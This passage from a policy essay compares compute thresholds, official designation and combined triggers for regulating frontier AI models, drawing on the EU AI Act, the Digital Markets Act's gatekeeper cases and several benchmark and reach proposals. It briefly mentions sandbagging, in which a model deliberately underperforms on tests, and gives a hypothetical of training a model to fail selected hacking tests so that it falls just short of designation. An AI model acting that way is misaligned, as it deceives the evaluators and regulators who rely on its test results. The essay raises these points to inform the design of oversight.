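An official who designates models can consider what compute leaves out, including test results, the number of users and the tools a model can operate, and can wait for evidence from actual use. Newsom commissioned Bommasani and colleagues to advise the state after his veto, and they concluded that training compute "should not be used alone". They cited the AI Act's list of designation criteria and its scientific panel as examples of flexibility. They also warned, citing experience with an earlier AI law in New York, that if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide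 that it doesn't. This is a reason to have an official make the decision, or at least check it.

Defenders of a fixed number reply that officials would rely on weak tests. Heim and Koessler note that an evaluator can show that a model has an ability but can rarely prove that it lacks one, and that small changes to a question's wording can change the result. Developers may choose favourable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the law-journal article, two competent evaluators can also disagree, and a small disagreement could decide whether the law applies. Test results also come too late for any duty that should apply during training.

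Transformer's main concern is cost. If a regulator drops the compute threshold and relies on capabilities alone, somebody has to test every new model, which would be "a death knell for many startups". An official could test only some models instead, but would need a way to choose them. The number of users is one possible criterion, but nobody can count users until after release.

Weak tests are also a problem for defenders of a fixed threshold, because their plan uses the same tests to decide which safeguards a model needs once it has crossed the threshold. The threshold mainly reduces the damage from a bad test. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model above the threshold, its safeguards may be too light, but the regulator still knows the model exists and receives reports about it. If officials rely on tests alone, the same mistake could leave the model with no special oversight.

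### Planning, equal treatment and singling out

Other arguments for a number come from the rule of law, and they would hold even if officials were just as accurate. A developer that knows the threshold can budget for compliance before it rents the chips, or choose a smaller training run knowing that the heavier duties won't apply. Under designation, it may not find out whether they apply until it has spent the money. Its customers face the same uncertainty. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, doubts that many foreign businesses will want to depend on models that the US government could cut off overnight.

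A number also treats like cases alike, at least by its own measure. Two companies that each use 2 × 10²⁶ operations are both over the line, whatever officials think of them. An official with discretion could designate a company that has quarrelled with the government and overlook its rival. Even the possibility of designation gives a company a reason to stay on good terms with officials. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues that under Executive Order 14409 "the administration can make winners and losers". Developers take part in the order's review process voluntarily. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, wrote on X that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

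Supporters of official judgement can answer that somebody also had to choose the number, and that a government can choose one that favours particular firms without naming them, as the French and German push for a higher EU threshold suggests. A compute threshold can also be unfair because it imposes the same duties on very different models. A model that writes working cyberattacks may have used the same number of operations as one that only translates between 200 languages.

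Lawmakers can also restrain officials. Hickok's own examples of good practice are drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies exercise judgement under some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that a court can review. Her objection is therefore to secret designation, and an agency could meet much of it by publishing its criteria and giving reasons for each decision.

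### Reasons to keep the tests secret

Publishing everything has drawbacks. Hickok acknowledges that if the government released its tests for hacking ability, adversaries could work out which attacks it can and can't detect. The law-journal article adds that developers who know which benchmarks decide whether they are covered might train their models to get a particular score without changing what the models can do.

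Suppose officials ask a model to exploit 50 known software flaws and designate it if it exploits at least 20. A developer that had the list could train the model to fail on 31 of the flaws. The model would then fall just short of designation but be about as dangerous as before. Officials can prevent this by hiding the list. Lawmakers can't protect a compute threshold this way, because developers have to know the number to apply it.

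But secrecy also removes the protections that designation would need to meet the rule-of-law objections. Hickok points out that smaller companies and outside researchers would not know where the threshold is or how officials set it. They also could not check whether officials apply it consistently. A government could reduce the conflict by publishing the kinds of ability it tests for and the level that leads to designation, while keeping the test questions secret.

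### How many models officials would have to judge

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards favours individual decisions when there are few cases. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so officials could get to know each one. A review would also cost little compared with the model itself. A $2 million review, for example, would add about 3% to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the chips in a run of 10²⁶ operations.

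The same review would add nearly 30% to the cost of a $7 million training run of 10²⁵ operations, and that share would grow as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $1.9 million four years later, less than the review. Individual judgement is therefore affordable for the very largest models but much less so for models near the EU threshold.

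There will also be more models to judge. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶, with the number added each year increasing. Reviewing all 165 at $2 million each would cost $330 million. The paper presents this growth as a problem for fixed thresholds, which cover more and more models unless someone raises them and could overwhelm regulators. Officials with the power to designate could review only the most advanced models, but they would still have to track the rest to know which those are. Even Hooker, who is critical of compute thresholds, notes that governments have a severe shortage of technical staff, and this is a bigger problem when officials must judge every case.

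### Where the two sides disagree

Six questions divide the two sides, and each is at least partly open to evidence:

1. Accuracy: does a number or an official miss fewer dangerous systems, and which of them covers fewer harmless ones?
2. Gaming: can a developer more easily stay below a known number, or mislead the people who assess its model?
3. Speed: do officials act on a new danger sooner than lawmakers or regulators update an old number?
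4. Political pressure: do companies and politicians have more influence over individual designations, or over where the number is set and whether it changes?
5. Consistency: do officials treat similar systems alike, and does a number do any better once people start arguing about how to count?
6. Legal durability: does a designation survive in court as well as a number does, given that a designated company can challenge the reasons for its own case, while a company above a statutory threshold may have to challenge the law itself?

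## The case for combining a number with official judgement

Some lawmakers treat a numerical threshold as a rebuttable presumption and let officials add companies that it wrongly leaves out. This reduces both over-inclusion, through rebuttals, and under-inclusion, through additions. The threshold settles the clear cases, so officials can focus on the doubtful ones.

The presumption also makes the company responsible for producing evidence. If officials had to prove their case, the company would gain by withholding what it knows, but withholding evidence doesn't help it rebut a presumption.

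The EU AI Act has all these parts but is too new to show how well they work together. The EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, has a longer record. It puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large digital platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. For example, gatekeepers may not favour their own products and must let users move their data elsewhere. The DMA deals with market power rather than safety, but it also has to pick a few companies out of many.

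### How the DMA picks gatekeepers

A gatekeeper has to meet three conditions. For each one, the law gives numbers that create a presumption.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
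| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the foreseeable future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the numerical thresholds has two months to notify the European Commission, which must then designate it within 45 working days of receiving complete information. If the company doesn't notify the Commission and then ignores a request for the missing information, the Commission can designate it using the information it already has.

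The company can send a rebuttal with its notification. The company has to show that "exceptionally", because of the way the service operates, it does not meet the conditions despite meeting the numbers. The Commission can reject the rebuttal within the same 45 working days unless the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If they do, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. Under the DMA's introductory text, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 23*, how far the company exceeds the user numbers is relevant, but the Commission should disregard arguments about how to define the market or about the efficiency of the company's conduct.

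If a company falls below the numerical thresholds, the Commission must prove that it meets every condition, using factors such as network effects, the cost of switching to a competitor, and the company's access to data. The Commission should aim to give a preliminary view within six months and finish within twelve. It can also designate a company that is still on its way to an entrenched position, and can then impose only some of the duties.

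Under the DMA, a gatekeeper's duties begin six months after designation. The Commission must review each gatekeeper at least every three years, look for new ones every year, and publish the list. It can reopen a decision at any time if the facts change or if it relied on misleading information. It can also update the method for counting users but not the thresholds themselves, whereas the AI Act lets it change the compute threshold.

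### What each route has produced

In September 2023 the European Commission designated six companies as gatekeepers for 22 services. All of these decisions were based on numerical thresholds, according to Lexxion's *Rebutting the gatekeeper status*. The Commission has since added Booking.com and Apple's iPadOS and removed Facebook Marketplace, which brings the total to seven gatekeepers with 23 services, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

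| Service | Met the numbers? | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 22 services | Yes | Notifications, July 2023 | Designated, 5 September 2023 | About two months |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Yes | Investigations, 5 September 2023 | Not designated, 12 February 2024 | Five months |
| iPadOS | No | Investigation, 5 September 2023 | Designated, 29 April 2024 | Nearly eight months |
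| X (social network) | Yes | Investigation, 13 May 2024 | Not designated, 16 October 2024 | Five months |
| Facebook Marketplace | No longer | Meta's request, 5 March 2024 | Removed, 23 April 2025 | Over 13 months |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Yes | Notification, 27 November 2025 | Not designated, 5 February 2026 | Ten weeks |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | No | Investigations, 18 November 2025 | No announced decision by 6 December 2026 | Over 12 months |

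At least seven services have therefore met the numerical thresholds and avoided designation. The first four were Apple's messaging service and Microsoft's search engine, browser and advertising service. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services* confirms that the two companies had notified all four in July 2023, so the process took about seven months. X had enough users, but the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Commission considered evidence of low and falling engagement relevant to X's rebuttal. The rebuttals seem to have worked as intended here, since a raw count of users does not distinguish somebody who opens an app once a month from somebody who runs a business through it.

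Meta removed business users from Marketplace and argued that it was now only for private sales. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and took it off the list on that basis alone, without considering Meta's other argument that Marketplace was not an important gateway.

iPadOS, the only completed addition, had about eleven times the required number of business users and was just short of the required number of end users. The Commission expected it to reach that number soon.

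### The cloud investigations

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU, are a harder test of the power to add services that don't meet the Digital Markets Act's thresholds. User counts suit a social network better than a cloud service, which sells mostly to businesses whose customers may not know they are using it.

In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to designate them. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists high switching costs and large, entrenched customer bases among the reasons. It also says that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud service, and that the two companies appear to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems.

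ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from a law-and-economics think tank, objects that the Commission has confused being a gatekeeper with being large, and that these would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative criteria. AWS argues that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* wants the Commission to investigate Google's cloud service as well. A numerical threshold would have determined whether Google belonged in the same group, but the Commission chose which companies to investigate.

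*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's sources expected a decision that month. The twelve-month target for the investigations passed on 18 November. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) still cited a Reuters report that designation was coming, but the Commission had announced nothing. Even if the Commission decides before the end of the year, the duties will start about 19 months after the investigations opened.

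The Commission can designate a company that falls below the thresholds, but only for one of the ten kinds of service listed in the DMA. Cloud computing and virtual assistants are on the list, but general-purpose AI models are not. Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026) reports that many participants in the first review of the DMA wanted it to cover more of AI and cloud computing. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded in April that the law was "fit for purpose" and needed no revision. According to Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA*, however, the Commission left open the possibility of treating some AI services as virtual assistants or creating a new category for them. Adding a category would require new legislation.

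### A public screen with secret tests behind it

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposes a different combination for AI in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (August 2026), a response to Executive Order 14409 and its classified tests. She accepts that the government has good reasons to review powerful models before release and to keep some of its methods secret, but she objects that developers don't know what triggers a review.

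She bases her proposal on export control. For decades the US government has published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths and levels of computer performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its methods for assessing products classified. For AI, she suggests that officials publish a compute or capability threshold and update it as the technology changes. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. Officials would then run classified tests on the models that cross the threshold.

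The screen has a more modest role than the DMA's numbers. It gets a model reviewed, and the tests decide what happens next. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while officials gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

The government would have to give written reasons for the outcome, leaving out only narrowly defined secrets, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. If the review ran out of time, the developer could release the model. That would protect developers from open-ended delays, but a slow tester could let a dangerous model through unless officials used another power in time.

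Publishing the threshold but not the test questions would resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and predictability. But the comparison with export control is weaker for a capability threshold than for a compute threshold, because a manufacturer can read a chip's speed off its specification sheet, and no such sheet exists for a model's hacking ability.

De Mooy recognises that a compute screen will miss some models, so she would have officials watch for abilities gained after the main training run, and for incidents and wide use. She also wants the review to cover systems of several AI agents that share tools and memory, since each model might look harmless when tested alone. Whoever assembled the system would then be accountable as well. Her piece doesn't set out a procedure for adding a particular model that falls below the screen, and the DMA's record suggests this is the hardest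 part of a combined trigger to use.

### Whether the combination earns its cost

Officials applying the DMA's numerical thresholds dealt with 22 services in about two months. Without the presumption those thresholds create, they have so far needed nearly eight months for one service and over a year for two others. Combining a number with official judgement therefore keeps most of the speed of a fixed number in clear cases.

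It has also led to a limited amount of litigation. The European Commission's annual report listed pending cases by Apple, Meta and Opera over designations, and an appeal by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, over the evidence a rebuttal needs. Some of these disputes could arise under any numerical threshold, because somebody always has to decide what to count. Apple, for example, contests the Commission's treatment of its App Store as a single service. Opera's case comes from the official judgement. Opera makes a competing browser and sued because the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's Edge. A rebuttal can therefore lead to a lawsuit whether the Commission accepts or rejects it.

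Officials have used the power to add companies, but rarely and slowly. All three additions completed or under way concern companies that were already gatekeepers for something else. The Commission had much of the information it needed, and it cited Amazon's and Microsoft's existing status as evidence of their impact on the market. Nothing in the record shows that it could find a company it was not already watching. In AI, the main worry is a developer that regulators are not watching, such as a little-known laboratory with a small but dangerous model.

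The invented example of 100 models shows why this imbalance matters. The low line covered 31 harmless models and missed one dangerous one, at a total cost of €113 million. Suppose the developers of 20 harmless and 4 dangerous models file rebuttals that cost €1 million each to review, and officials release 16 of the harmless models. That saves €32 million in needless oversight and costs €24 million in reviews, so the total falls to €105 million. But if officials also release one dangerous model by mistake, the total rises to €155 million. A 16% chance of that mistake would cancel the expected gain of €8 million.

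Suppose officials instead spend €10 million examining 10 of the 60 models below the threshold. Finding the dangerous one would prevent €50 million of expected harm, so the search is worth the money if it has more than a 20% chance of finding that model. With these figures, additions could save much more than rebuttals, because missing a dangerous model costs 25 times as much as overseeing a harmless one.

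The procedure in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) favours exempting companies that meet its numerical thresholds over designating companies that fall below them. A company that wants to escape designation has a reason to start the process, and it supplies the evidence. No company has a reason to report that it should be designated despite falling below the thresholds, so officials have to find the case, gather the evidence and prove every condition.

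Lawmakers can offset some of this. The DMA provides for an annual search for new gatekeepers, and the AI Act lets its scientific panel alert the Commission to a model. Lawmakers can also decide who bears the risk of delay. Under the DMA, a service has no gatekeeper duties while the Commission considers a serious rebuttal, so iMessage and Bing had none while theirs were considered. Under the AI Act, the strict duties apply as soon as a model meets the threshold. The AI Act's approach is safer for dangerous models because a developer can't delay oversight by filing a weak rebuttal.

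## Which measurements pick out dangerous systems

Fixed thresholds and case-by-case designation both require some way to measure AI systems. A good measurement would be high for dangerous systems and low for harmless ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether any proposed measurement does this, since that would take an agreed list of dangerous and harmless models. Researchers have mostly studied how well each measurement tracks what a model can do, which is only an indirect sign of danger.

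### How many models a compute threshold covers

A compute threshold becomes less useful if it ends up covering nearly every new model. The April 2025 forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated how fast the covered group will grow, using four main assumptions:

1. The total computation used for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
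2. Training released models takes 40% of that total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
3. The largest training run each year takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run share about 90% of training compute, the next factor of ten shares about 9%, and so on, much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

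A program then draws random model sizes within each band until it has used up that band's compute, and counts the models above each threshold. In 2023, for example, the top band had 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about six models averaging 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain assumptions gives the 90% ranges in brackets.

| Models above | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
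|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When the researchers applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within its range, but they had used data from the same years to choose the assumptions, which makes the match weaker evidence for the method. The medians are probably a little low, since the database lists only notable models. On the other hand, some of the models counted may never be sold in the EU.

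The evidence since then is patchy. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. An undated count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists 33 publicly disclosed models at 10²⁵ or more, but developers often keep their compute secret. The forecast's median implies 32 new models above 10²⁵ during 2026, which fits Bertuzzi's report in April of that year that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. Total compute may be growing more slowly than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI reported on its *Data Insights* page in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, although this figure and the forecast's figure of 4.1 may not cover the same computers.

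In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, announced a collection of six studies by outside experts on how to classify models under the AI Act. The experts' views are not the Commission's. The study on compute recommends raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the lower threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. It proposes setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it twice a year. According to the forecast, though, a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover about 24 models by the end of 2026 and twice as many a year later, so the regulator would soon have to raise it again.

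A threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of that run, the forecast's median is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would also release models from oversight just because someone had trained a bigger one. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to make a model dangerous, that model is still dangerous after another developer uses 10²⁸. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not publish.

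### Why compute predicts less than it used to

More compute in the main phase of training still makes a model better on average, but the Joint Research Centre study finds that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This matters for a safety threshold because regulators worry about particular abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a pathogen.

Training after the main run can also add a lot of ability with little compute. The study estimates that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its main training run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, used about 20% of its compute after the main phase, which the study's experts say they would not have predicted a year earlier. Researchers also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on high-quality artificial examples, which raised its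 accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Small models improved this way still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones.

As Hooker argued, a model's ability also depends increasingly on how people use it, which a training threshold doesn't measure. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, much faster than total compute capacity. *Beyond Training* points out that developers can also compress a capable model to run on ordinary computers.

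OpenAI's smaller reasoning models are an early example of capable models that a compute threshold can miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in maths and coding only a few months after o1 came out. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the model reached 10²⁶ operations.

New abilities also spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that in December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap of six to seven months in October. So even if a threshold catches the first model with a dangerous ability, officials may have only a few months before people can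 download a model with a similar one.

Compute is still useful despite these limits. The Joint Research Centre study calls it the best available proxy before a model is released, and developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of cutting their compute. Compute can also help a regulator spot errors. If a model performs unusually well for its reported compute, either the developer has found a better method or the report is wrong, and both are worth investigating.

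### Combining test scores into one number

The AI Act's real question is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and compute is only evidence of that. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest answering it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Their study is part of the same collection. They demonstrated the method on 33 models and four benchmarks:

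- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- GPQA-Diamond, science questions that can take an expert over half an hour
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of maths problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks

The method has five steps:

1. Test all the models and put the scores in a table.
2. Rescale each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that one with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate.
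3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that best captures how the models differ. The first component, which the study treats as general capability, explained 69% of the variation.
4. Use the weights to calculate one score for each model.
5. Choose a reference model. Any model that scores at least as high has "high-impact capabilities".

With benchmark results written as fractions, the formula is:

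score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. The formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. After rescaling, the four benchmarks count almost equally, so a plain average would probably rank the models similarly.

To save money, a developer could stop testing early if its model did badly. In the study's illustration, testing starts with MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, and ends if the model scores below 65%. The next tests are GPQA-Diamond and MATH, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass these would take the more expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one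 skilled person more than three days.

The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. With GPT-4o as the reference, 9 of the 33 models qualify, but with o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two do. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, and say that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic than GPT-4o. The method therefore produces what looks like a fixed threshold, but an official has to decide where to set it.

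In a test of the ranking's stability, adding random noise of about 5 percentage points to the results left roughly 96% of all pairs of models in the same order. That is reassuring for the ranking as a whole, but noise could still move the few models near a trigger's threshold across it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have qualified with about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-Diamond. Even the smallest amount of noise in the study, 2.5 points, could easily change whether a model that close qualified.

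A test that goes wrong can cause a much larger error. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last, below far weaker models, because it repeatedly ran out of space before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small older model, got a higher maths score than GPT-4o, which is probably also a mistake in the data. The study presents its table as a proof of concept with known failures. A regulator would have to be more careful and notice when a strong model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability.

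Benchmarks also become less useful over time. The study counts one as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score, and it suggests that HumanEval might already have stopped separating the top models by May 2025. It recommends updating the benchmarks, the threshold, the set of models and the testing instructions every six months. As the best models improve, the threshold would normally rise. An open-weight model could then lose its classification while people were still downloading it, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

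### Tests for particular harms

General ability is a poor guide to some dangers. A model might do badly at maths and programming but answer detailed questions about nerve agents accurately. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a dual trigger, under which a model could qualify for heightened oversight through either its general capabilities or its results on safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks test for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, manipulation of users, and behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control.

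Testing every model for everything would be expensive, so the proposal has two tiers. All models take a cheap test of general capability and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score high on the first or raise concerns on the second get detailed tests, as do models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. This saves money but partly undermines the reason for having a second trigger. A small model with dangerous knowledge of chemistry could score low on the capability test and never be tested on chemistry, unless somebody already knew it was meant for sensitive work.

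Tests for hacking are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many are narrow, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren also warns that fixed questions can miss dangers that human experts would find by attacking the model.

Some safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it could carry them out. A developer can improve a model's score on the first kind by training it to refuse, but someone who steals or downloads the model may be able to undo that training. The European Commission already says that safeguards generally don't stop a model from presenting systemic risk. Tests of what a model can do without its safeguards are therefore more useful for deciding which models need oversight than tests of whether it refuses.

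### How many people use a model

The AI Act also treats reach as a source of systemic risk. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach is only one of the criteria the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which excludes somebody who only reads an article a chatbot wrote. Under their proposal, every company that hosts a model for many people, even if another developer built it, would report monthly how many users had sent the model more than a set number of requests. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model.

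Users are harder to count when they reach a model through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. One API customer may be a single researcher or an app with a million users. The proposal would therefore have the app's owner report as well, and it accepts a little double counting. It rejects surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and it rejects download counts because they are a poor measure of use.

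Nobody knows yet where to set the threshold. Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing one. They expect that companies with at least a few thousand users would have to report, which could mean hundreds of companies. But they expect a model's reach to matter for systemic risk only once it has millions of users.

The number of people who use a model points to a different kind of danger. A widely used model with a political or cultural bias could gradually shift what millions of people believe, even if it is far from the most capable. According to the study, this kind of harm is almost certainly happening already but is unlikely to be catastrophic. The study also finds that most of the duties for models with systemic risk could address it, although some, such as protecting a model from theft, mainly concern dangerous capabilities. A user count would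 miss other dangers, such as a terrorist running a downloaded model on a private computer, because that use would not be counted.

### Covering the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose selecting developers for oversight instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

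One of their arguments is that compute has become hard to define. For example, lawmakers would have to decide whether to count a failed training run, or a new model whose design was discovered by an older model that was already covered. A spending rule avoids these questions. Lawmakers also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report regularly on everything it is building. The rule would cover o3-mini along with the rest of OpenAI's work.

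They also argue that some of the danger comes from the company rather than any one model, so a rule about individual models would miss it. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are harmless separately, such as a skilled agent that doesn't know dangerous biology and a weaker model that does.

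Ball and Ramakrishnan reject dangerous abilities as a trigger because developers would then have a reason not to look for them, and the public currently relies on developers to find them. A company covered because of its spending would stay covered even if it tested less. Using the capability scores and safety benchmarks above as triggers would also discourage testing, unless the law required the tests.

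The obvious objection is that a small company could also build a dangerous model, or make one by training an open-weight model further on dangerous data. The extra training would cost a tiny fraction of what the original did, much as the 1.3-billion-parameter model became better at maths with 2% more compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need special oversight, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. If dangerous abilities spread to a manageable number of smaller firms, they say, lawmakers could write a separate rule for those firms. If the abilities spread further, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, but they suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of the best AI models.

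A spending threshold may also need updating more often than the paper expects. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion threshold might well have missed Anthropic in 2023, although the first figure leaves out some research costs, such as salaries. By late 2026 it was about a fortieth of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, so a company could now cross it while far from the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for large developers is lower still, because it covers 36 months, though the bill also requires a model above 10²⁶ operations.

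### When each measurement is available and what it gets wrong

| Measurement | When it is known | Cost of measuring | Dangerous systems it misses | Harmless systems it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A few weeks before the main training run | Very low | Small specialised models, and models that gain ability from later training or tools | Older and inefficient models |
| General capability score | After training | About $1,000 and three days of work per benchmark at most | Specialised models, and strong models that a faulty test marks down | Capable models without dangerous knowledge |
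| Safety benchmarks | After training | High, especially with human experts | Models with a danger that nobody tests for | Models that give alarming answers but little practical help |
| Number of users | After release | Low per company, but hundreds may have to report | Dangerous models with few users | Popular models with modest abilities |
| Developer's spending | Before training, from the annual budget | Low | Models from small companies, including modified open-weight models | Harmless models from large companies |

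Only compute and spending are available early enough to decide which duties apply during training.

The way a law combines measurements affects which errors it makes. Suppose two measurements each miss 30% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. A law that covers a model if either measurement is high would miss 9% of dangerous models, while one that requires both to be high would miss 51%. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act require both a high compute count and a large company for their heavier duties, which protects small developers but lets more dangerous models through. Vanschoren's dual trigger needs only one of its two conditions, so it would miss fewer dangerous models and cover more harmless ones.

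In practice the mistakes are related, so adding measurements helps less than you would expect from the 9%. A small company's model for designing toxic molecules could have low training compute, poor general test scores and a few dozen users. Four of the five measurements would miss it because they measure size or general ability. A safety benchmark for chemistry could catch it, but only if somebody had a reason to test that model.

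## Whether companies can avoid the trigger

A company that knows what a trigger measures may be able to lower the measurement without reducing the danger. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI developers do this with training compute, and the secrecy around their figures would make one difficult. Banking has much better data, because American law has attached duties to a bank's total assets for decades and banks report those assets every quarter. Economists can therefore see which banks stop just short of a threshold.

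### Banks that stop just short of $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to examinations by a consumer regulator, annual stress tests, and a cap that roughly halved the average debit-card fee. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a New York Fed blog post, compares bank sizes in the five or so years before and after the Act. Among quarterly asset figures between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. Economists call this kind of clustering bunching. There was no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

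Banks also crossed the $10 billion line less often after the Act. Those just below it spent the next four quarters above it in 25 of 167 cases (15%) before the Act and in 16 of 217 (7%) afterwards.

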